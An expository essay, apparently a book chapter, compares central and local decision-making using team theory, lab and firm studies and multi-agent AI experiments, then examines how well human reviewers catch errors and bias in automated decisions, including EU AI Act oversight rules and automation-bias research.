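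Google has continued in this direction. Google Research's page of Jonathan Zolla's publications lists a 2026 paper on a new network that combines B4 with the company's other long-distance network and divides its core into separate regions to contain faults. Another 2026 paper describes how engineers use software to search for combinations of events that would break the central routing rules. They used it to reproduce several recent bugs and confirm that their fixes worked. The search covers only the events that the engineers included in their model.

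## Central, local and mixed steering compared

A centre that misses many disturbances may still do better than the people it could delegate to. Justifying delegation requires comparing central and local control on the same problem, and the simplest theory of that comparison favours the centre.

### The advantage of pooled information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out this theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). By a team they meant people who all want the same result but who know different things and make different decisions. Suppose member *i* learns *xᵢ* and follows a rule *rᵢ* that turns it into an action, while a central decision-maker learns everything, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), and chooses all the actions by a single rule *r*. If *u* measures how good the result is, then

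max E[*u*(*x*, *r*(*x*))] ≥ max E[*u*(*x*, *r*₁(*x*₁), …, *rₙ*(*xₙ*))]

On average, the best central rule does at least as well as the best set of separate rules, because the centre can copy those rules by using only *x*₁ to choose the first member's action, only *x*₂ to choose the second's, and so on.

For example, suppose that each of two floors in the office building is cold on half of all mornings, independently of the other. The boiler can warm one floor, but if both floors open their valves, neither gets enough heat. If each valve opens whenever its own floor is cold, the boiler warms a cold floor only when exactly one floor is cold, which happens on half of all mornings. No other pair of separate rules does better. Keeping the upper valve shut, for instance, avoids clashes but leaves the upper floor without heat. A computer that reads both thermometers can also pick a floor when both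 are cold, so it warms a cold floor on three-quarters of mornings.

The computer loses this advantage if its orders are often late. If a share *p* of them arrive too late to help, it succeeds on 0.75 × (1 − *p*) of mornings, which is less than half once *p* exceeds one-third. In general, if a centre would succeed with probability *C* when its orders are always on time, and local decisions succeed with probability *L*, the centre does worse than local decisions once the late share exceeds 1 − *L*/*C*.

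Real centres also violate the theorem's other assumptions. They don't receive all the local information, partly because some of it is knowledge of a kind that Hayek thought people could not pass on, and they may be unable to use what they do receive. An ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless report, but a tired officer has to read it first. The theorem also assumes that subordinates carry out orders exactly and share the centre's goal, so they have no reason to exaggerate in their reports. Marschak and Radner allowed for the first problem by subtracting the cost of gathering and sending information from a team's results. Once that cost is included, separate decisions can produce better results than central ones.

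### The difficulty of planning for separate decision-makers

Delegation also makes it harder to find the best plan, as Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). They considered a system whose state changes over a fixed number of steps, partly by chance and partly in response to decisions. If one decision-maker always sees the full state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. Polynomial time means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor. If two decision-makers each see only part of the state, no method can find the best plan in polynomial time in every case, even if their combined views would reveal the full state.

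Part of the difficulty comes from seeing only part of the state. This makes planning hard even for a single decision-maker, although nobody has proved that the single-agent problem has no quick solution. But a single decision-maker can summarise everything seen so far as a set of probabilities and plan from there. With two decision-makers, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other has seen. The planner therefore has to compare whole plans.

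Suppose two people each make five yes-or-no decisions and each get one of two possible readings between consecutive decisions. Each person's plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ possible plans for each person and 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, for the pair. Clever methods can skip many of these, but Bernstein and colleagues' result means that no method avoids this rapid growth in the search in all cases.

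This affects an organisation less than one might expect, because the theorem concerns the best plan in the worst case, and a fire brigade can do well with simple rules that nobody has proved optimal. The problem also gets much easier when the decision-makers barely affect each other, because one can then plan for each separately. The result matters most where people act separately but have to fit their actions together. Somebody then has to work out their rules beforehand, and this is often a job for a centre, even if it gives no orders on the day.

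### Experiments on people

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951), the psychologist Harold Leavitt compared four communication patterns in groups of five students. The students sat around a table with partitions between them. Each had a card with five out of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. They had to find it by passing notes through slots. In the "wheel", four students could write only to the fifth, while in the "circle", each could write to two neighbours. The other two patterns were a chain and a Y shape. Each group played 15 rounds.

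The wheel groups' fastest rounds took 32 seconds on average, compared with about 50 for the circle groups. The circle groups also sent more notes and made more errors, but their members enjoyed the work more. The task suited central control very well, because the student at the centre only had to collect four notes and compare five cards to solve it.

Marvin Shaw's *Communication Networks* (1964) reviewed the experiments that followed Leavitt's. On simple tasks like Leavitt's, centralised groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons, but on more complex ones, such as arithmetic problems, decentralised groups were faster in all 18. Shaw attributed this to saturation, meaning that the person in the middle had too many messages to handle and too much to work out. These counts don't show how large each difference was, but 18 out of 18 would be unlikely by chance.

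Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon had offered another explanation in 1955, that the wheel mainly saved its members the work of organising themselves. They found that groups with different networks did about equally well once they had agreed on who would do what. If they were right, a central structure helps most when a group is new or its members change often, and may help an experienced group much less.

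In *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, Jin and Levis (1990) added time pressure. They ran 15 teams, each with two people and a computer as the third member, through a simulated naval air defence in which they had to identify approaching aircraft and assign interceptors to them. In the parallel organisation, three equals each defended a sector and exchanged information about aircraft where their radar views overlapped. In the hierarchy, two subordinates each defended a sector but had to report any aircraft in the overlap to a supervisor and wait for a command.

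As Jin and Levis shortened the time available, accuracy eventually collapsed, on average at 62.5 seconds in the hierarchy and 58.6 seconds in the parallel organisation. They had predicted that the hierarchy would need more time, because its subordinates had the heaviest minimum workload, and they considered the prediction confirmed. But the evidence is too weak to confirm it, because the collapse point varied a lot between teams, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 17.3 seconds. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a standard error of about 5.2 seconds for the difference, which is itself only about four seconds. Every team worked under both structures, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Jin and Levis only compared the averages.

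Accuracy also varied less from team to team in the hierarchy at most time limits. When members decide more for themselves, the team's accuracy depends more on each member's skill. A navy that has to rely on whichever crew is on duty may accept a slightly slower system in exchange for fewer terrible results.

A Dutch experiment came close to testing the theorem on pooled information directly. Post, Rasker and Schraagen (*The role of communication and coordination in team decision making*, 1997) had 77 students fight fires in a simulated city of 76 buildings with only six fire-fighting units. Three small fires in one part of the city signalled that a hospital or factory would soon catch fire. The students had to spot the pattern, search the map for the threatened building, and pull units away from smaller fires early enough to get there.

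| Who made the decisions | Enough units at the large fire in time |
| --- | --- |
| One person with all the information | 12% |
| Two people who could talk freely | 29% |
| Two people limited to standard messages, both knowing the pattern | 7% |
| Two people limited to standard messages, one knowing the pattern | 2% |

The person working alone had everything the theorem's central decision-maker needs except time. In the pairs, one student could search the map while the other moved units, but this division of work helped only when they could talk freely. The standard messages could carry all the data the task required, and Post and colleagues had expected from their task analysis alone that pairs limited to these messages would do just as well. In free conversation, students also told each other what they were doing and discussed strategy between rounds. The experiment can't separate the effects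 of better coordination and faster learning, since the same conversations allowed both.

A second person doesn't always help. Wolbers's *Unified command?* reports preliminary computer-based experiments in which fire commanders who worked alone understood the situation best. This is compatible with the earlier result, because talking to a colleague takes attention away from the fire, and this may outweigh the colleague's help when the task is to keep track of events and there is little work to share. Understanding a fire is also only part of putting it out, so the commanders' scores don't show who would have saved more of the building.

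### Firms in the Great Recession

Laboratory teams last only a few hours, and their members don't lose their jobs if they fail. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied real manufacturers in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021). They used surveys from ten OECD countries, carried out before the 2008 recession, along with US census data. The surveys measured how much plant managers could decide without asking headquarters, including how much they could invest and whether they could hire a permanent employee or introduce a new product.

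In theory, a crisis could favour either local or central control. Local knowledge becomes more valuable because conditions change quickly and plans go out of date. But a crisis may also call for painful cuts, which a plant manager is likely to resist and headquarters can impose. Aghion and colleagues found that in the industries the crisis hit hardest, firms that had delegated more beforehand did better than centralised firms. They concluded that local information had mattered more than the ability to impose cuts.

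The design rules out some simple objections. The study measured delegation before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused it. It also tested whether the advantage of delegation was greater in the hardest-hit industries. A trait that helps a firm equally in every industry, such as a good brand, couldn't explain such a difference.

But nobody assigned firms to delegate at random. Firms that trust their plant managers may have chosen better managers, or may have a workforce that accepts shorter hours in a slump. If such advantages pay off mainly in bad times, they could look like an effect of delegation. Aghion and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured. It is therefore uncertain whether a centralised firm would have gained by delegating in 2007 to the managers it already had. The study also provides little evidence about abolishing the centre, since even the most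 decentralised of these firms had a headquarters that chose the plant managers and controlled large investments.

### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents allow much cleaner experiments, because researchers can run the same agents on the same task under different structures. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents that could not communicate and whose answers the system simply combined, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct contact between agents. Here are the average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

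| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the range of results, from an improvement of 80.8% over a single agent to a loss of 70.0%. The improvement is for teams with a coordinator doing financial analysis. The loss is for agents doing Minecraft planning without any communication, who succeeded only 17% of the time, so the two extremes don't show the effect of moving from central to local control. Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the difference between a team and a single agent was −0.3%.

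The structure of the task mattered far more than whether the team had a coordinator. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone into place and craft it. A coordinator would have one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Coordinated teams and teams of equals differed by at most five percentage points, and the equals did better on three of the five tasks. The difference on software is especially uncertain, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

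A lone agent is in one sense the most centralised arrangement, because everything it learns goes into a single memory. The Minecraft results match what Marschak and Radner's theorem predicts, while the financial results show where the theorem stops applying. An agent with a limited number of steps has too little time to follow every lead, even though it could in principle use all the information a team would collect.

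Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. They tested models from 2025, the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can do far more alone, so if the threshold still holds, a team will now be a poor choice for many of these tasks.

### What a central checker adds

A coordinator can also catch mistakes. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, each with a 5% chance of an error, and a single error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

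1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now suppose a checker sees every result and catches and corrects four errors in five. Each subtask then has a 1% chance of an error that gets through, and the chance that the job fails drops to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

A coordinator can also make its own mistakes, such as dividing the job badly. If these mistakes ruin 3% of jobs, about 12% fail in total. They would have to ruin about a third of jobs before the team would be better off without a coordinator.

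The result depends heavily on how good the checker is. If it relies on the same faulty source as the agents and catches only half of their errors, 22% of jobs fail. A checker that uses the same model as the agents may have the same blind spots, so how well it catches one kind of error may not predict how well it catches another. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) accounts for this correlation when deriving limits on how much a second check can reduce errors.

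The example is also better evidence for checking than for central command, because the job would fail just as rarely if each agent checked a colleague's work equally well. A central checker has an advantage only with errors that nobody can see within a single subtask, such as two calculations that are each correct but use different currencies.

The measurements by Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion but are easy to misread. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without communication, 7.8 in teams of equals and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. This factor estimates, from records of the agents' output, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that teams without communication made 17 times as many mistakes as single agents. They failed on 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents, a ratio of only about 1.2. Once Kim and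 colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor did not significantly predict success.

### Settings between the extremes

If both extremes have drawbacks, a mixture may do better than either. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings on a scale from fully central to fully decentralised, using the same model and five agents throughout. At the central end, one agent plans the work, assigns it to others and reviews the results. At the decentralised end, whichever agent holds the task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. At the 13 settings in between, a coordinator breaks the task into pieces and assigns each piece at random to the central or the decentralised method, with a probability that depends on the setting.

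In five of six cases, at least one mixed setting had a higher average accuracy than both extremes. Luck alone could produce this result, because there were 13 mixed settings and only two extremes. If all 15 were equally good and differed only by chance, the best one would be a mixture 13 times out of 15, or in 5.2 cases out of six on average. Peng and colleagues ran most cases only three times, so chance could have affected the averages considerably. They do report that some settings were clearly better than others on some tasks, and that no setting was best everywhere.

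Another problem with the comparison is that only the mixed settings break the task into pieces beforehand, so any advantage they show may come from the division rather than the mixture. The pieces are also assigned at random, while most people would hope to benefit from mixing by sending each piece to the method that suits it. A negative result would therefore have been equally weak evidence against well-designed mixtures.

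### Structure or information

Comparisons of central and local decisions often change both who decides and how much information is available. A team of five agents may make five times as many searches as a single agent and have five times as much room for what it finds. If the team does better, the extra information may be the entire reason. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, take this objection from Ao and others, who proved that when two systems differ in both structure and information, it is impossible to tell from the results alone which difference mattered. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov knew of no published study of AI teams that avoided the problem.

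Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving every structure the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. But the teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) as a single agent to reach the same performance.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to make a fairer comparison. They had a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, using five ways of organising the agents. All five had the same tools, the same form of instructions and the same limit on the length of each answer, and none could search the web. The total computing still varied, and they reported it as one of the results. Three of their five predictions about how the structures would differ were in the right direction, but no difference between two structures was statistically significant after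 they corrected for the number of comparisons. With information held equal, structure may matter less than the earlier studies suggest, or 100 questions may be too few to detect its effect.

An experiment on people shows how much information alone can matter. In *The Impact of GPS Support on the Performance of Municipal Crisis Management*, Granlund, Granlund and Dahlbäck had teams of six fight simulated forest fires, with three people in a command post directing three in the field. Some command posts had a live display of every fire-fighting unit's position and surroundings, while others had a paper map and text messages. The chain of command was the same in both conditions.

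The 22 student teams lost less forest with the display, but the 18 professional teams showed no overall difference. Command posts staffed only by the rescue services did better with the display than with paper, while those that also included other municipal staff did worse with it. This pattern may not be reliable, because splitting 18 teams into four groups leaves only a few in each.

The display may also have changed how commanders led. Professionals who had it gave significantly more direct orders, such as to go to a particular position, than orders that left the method open. Professionals with paper maps showed no such preference. This fits the worry that commanders who see more will interfere more, but Granlund and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of direct orders between the two conditions. If the tendency is real, the objection about information is harder to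 answer, because giving the centre better information can itself make an organisation more centralised.

Yu and others make a similar point mathematically. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, prove that a team whose members can send each other unlimited messages can reproduce whatever a single agent does, simply by passing on everything. Any real difference must therefore come from what the messages leave out. They write the gain from passing a short message *m* in place of the full record *M* as

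gain = *H*(*M* | *m*) − *β*Δ

The first term is the amount of material the next agent doesn't have to read because the message leaves it out. Δ is the useful information lost, and *β* is the weight given to that loss. They assume it is larger for more capable models. Suppose a message leaves out 1,000 bits, of which 20 would have been useful. If *β* is 10 for a weak model, the net gain is 1,000 − (10 × 20) = 800. If *β* is 100 for a strong model, it is 1,000 − (100 × 20) = −1,000.

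In 18 comparisons, Yu and colleagues found that short messages helped when they kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. Stronger models gained less and sometimes did worse with short messages, because they could find the useful parts of a long record themselves. The theorem assumes that extra information never hurts. This is false for a decision-maker who gets distracted, but given these results it seems to become closer to true as models improve. That favours pooling information in one place, at least for work that a single agent has time to do.

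How much the objection matters depends on the decision being made. A city choosing between two complete systems for its fire service can reasonably compare them as they are, including their differences in radios and staff, without knowing which feature makes one better. But a city that wants to improve its present system needs to know which feature helps, because if the benefit comes from information, it can buy better radios and leave the chain of command alone.

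### Conditions that favour each arrangement

The theory and the experiments agree most about one condition, how strongly the parts depend on each other. The evidence for most of the other conditions comes from small experiments or from the histories of particular armies and companies.

| Condition | Favours the centre | Favours local decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Parts compete for something scarce or can get in each other's way | The best choice in one place hardly depends on the others |
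| Speed | Reports and orders travel faster than the trouble | The damage is done before an order could arrive |
| Knowledge | Sensors or short reports capture what matters | People on the spot notice things they can't easily report |
| Workload | The centre has few decisions to make, or simple ones | Many hard decisions arrive at once |
| Errors | Mistakes are visible only to someone who sees several parts | One wrong order would do harm everywhere |
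| Goals | Local decision-makers have reasons to put their own part first | They want the same result as the centre |

These conditions can conflict, and the rule for late orders gives a rough way to weigh two of them. On the two floors of the office building, coordination raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, so the computer could be late with up to a third of its orders before it did worse than the valves. If the floors had competed for heat only occasionally and coordination had raised the rate to just 55%, the computer would have done worse once more than one order in eleven was late.

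Who should decide can also differ between decisions within one organisation. When a fire service has two engines left and three calls waiting, a dispatcher should choose between the calls, because no crew can see all three. Once an engine arrives, the crew should decide whether the floor will bear their weight. If they find a tank of chemicals in the cellar, they should pull back without waiting for permission, then tell the dispatcher, who can warn the crew approaching from the other side.

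## What a person checking automated decisions can catch

When an organisation hands decisions to software, it usually keeps a person who can review and overrule each one. This is the most common form of human oversight, and it is an attempt to restore central control, because every decision has to pass one reviewer before it takes effect. The reviewer is meant to complete a control loop by reading the output, judging whether it is right, and blocking it if it isn't.

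*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms.

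### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, companies that supply such systems must build them so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

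- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

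An extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

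The article lists what the overseer must be able to do, but sets no standard for how many errors she should catch. Being able to override a decision also gives her few responses in the sense of Ashby's law, because she can reject a loan refusal without knowing what the right loan would be. The requirement about automation bias is especially weak, because a reviewer can know that people trust machines too much and still trust the one in front of her. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this psychological bias in the Act.

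### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such a job is difficult long before AI reached loan offices. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the tasks that they could not work out, along with the job of watching the machine.
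2. The operator therefore stops practising. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct the corrections.
3. The operator also loses track of the current situation. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.
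4. The machine hands over when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill than average.

Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

Monitoring a machine is also hard, because vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but found that operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

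Bainbridge saw a further problem when a computer is given decisions because it makes them better than people do. It considers more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator can't check its work in real time. The operator can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable, but the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".

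Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own, but *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* found the same ironies in case studies from three fields, although the technology had become faster and more reliable. Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, or practice on simulators where that was impractical. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

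A loan officer who approves each recommendation is busier than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply to her directly, but she still loses practice. After five years of reading the software's reasons and approving its recommendations, she has very little experience assessing an applicant from scratch, which she would have to do to discover that the reasons were wrong.

### When review adds errors

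Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 60% of the wrong ones, but also rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| Software's decision | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,445 | 555 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of her 555 objections, about one in nine, are justified. If each objection reverses the decision, the office ends up with 535 wrong decisions (40 she missed and 495 she wrongly reversed), compared with 100 from the software alone.

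The review may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she adds. Here a missed error would have to do more than about eight times (495 ÷ 60) as much harm as an overturned good decision. That is plausible if the software's error would make a family lose its home and the reviewer's would cause a week's delay.

In general, let *p* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she rejects. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, which means that

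*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

This reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the software is wrong more than 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%, of the time. If the software got 10% of claims wrong, she would catch 600 errors and overturn 450 good decisions, leaving 150 fewer errors overall. If the software's error rate fell below the threshold, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, would add more errors than she removed. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, she would have to reject fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions to reduce the number of errors.

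The EU's rule on confirming face matches can catch more wrong matches but also block more correct ones. If two reviewers each perform like this one and both must approve a match, they let through only 16% of wrong matches but block almost 10% of correct ones. That may be a good trade-off when a wrong match can lead to an arrest. These figures assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both start from the same photograph and the same high confidence score.

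### What happens when people and AI decide together

Real reviewers seem to follow a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

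People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the findings are directly relevant to human review.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

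| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no sound basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

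These averages combine very different experiments, many of them with students or online workers, and leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's, so the unfavourable case, where the machine is better than its reviewer, has probably become more common. It had already appeared among doctors by 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

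### Which errors reviewers miss

A reviewer is there mainly for the cases that the machine gets wrong, so average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%, which shows that expertise gives only partial protection. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't show how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

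In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, which a simple program could also have found by comparing two numbers. They caught about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as an emission, even though every screen displayed those rules.

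Attempts to make the workers more careful had little effect on their accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth did not improve it. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra effort made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy barely changed. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate and caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

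In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who began with three wrong figures did no better afterwards than those who began with three correct ones. This result runs against the common belief that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the experiment, makes the same claim about early experience. But more than half of the later figures in the experiment were wrong, so the workers had plenty of new reasons to be suspicious. The experiment can't show how well they would have done if only one figure in a hundred had been wrong.

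Bias is harder to catch than a wrong number, because each biased decision can look reasonable by itself. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured nobody, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. This held whether the AI favoured white or non-white candidates, so the participants were not simply acting on a prejudice they already had.

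The researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so a hurried participant had some reason to treat the recommendation as a tiebreaker. A recruiter who sees a clearly better applicant might resist the recommendation more. But bias can go unnoticed in close calls, because a reviewer who sees four applications can't detect a pattern that would be obvious to someone who counted the results of four thousand.

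Professionals don't always follow an AI's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others from a "fair" AI that ignored both. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the advice.

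The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues ignored a lot of good advice from AI, a tendency the researchers call algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Yet they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. A reviewer who often rejects an AI's advice can therefore still let much of its bias through.

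### Two exercises at the US Army War College

The task is harder for military planners, because they have no known correct answer to check a plan against. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Participants used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, a team in a war game about the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, yet one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team changed course so late that it nearly lost the game.

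It is easier to object to something in a proposal than to notice what is missing from it. In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the one Donovan had first recommended, so they had not simply accepted its recommendation. But Donovan left out Taiwan, and the strategists did not consider it either, though the lead facilitator thought they should have.

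Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They had no comparison team working without AI, and staff officers can also become attached to a colleague's bad plan. GPT-4o was already an older model, far behind the systems of late 2026, so the exercises are a poor guide to how often a current model would overlook resource limits. They also don't support the article's broader claim that generative AI is inherently unable to deal with the unprecedented, particularly as the students missed Taiwan too. The remark about the machine's approval is less likely to become outdated, because a planner whose software is nearly always right has more reason to defer to it, even when it is wrong.

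### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewed decision goes wrong, the reviewer can be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with a misleading indicator light.

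Suppose the benefits office expects its reviewer to clear 900 claims a day, at 30 seconds each, and shows her the software's recommendation and a one-page summary for each claim. She has full authority to reject any claim, but she doesn't have time to open the file, so she can't reliably stop wrong decisions. By the definition of control that Chin and colleagues use, she doesn't control the outcome. If a family loses its home because of a wrong decision, her manager can still point out that she approved it. The managers who set the pace and the company that sold the software have more control over the number of errors than she does.

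Green argues that oversight policies encourage this shift of blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from face recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the detectives could indeed have checked the suspect's whereabouts before arresting him. It is fair to blame reviewers when they had the evidence, time and authority to catch an error, but an organisation that withheld any of these shares the responsibility. Blaming the detectives alone also leaves the same software and procedure in use.

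### Where human review helps

Reviewers also did well in some of the experiments. People who knew birds well raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, and even online workers with no special training caught four out of five confused digits. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI worked together better on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than on choosing among fixed options. On creative tasks, they outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, though with only 34 results this could have been due to chance.

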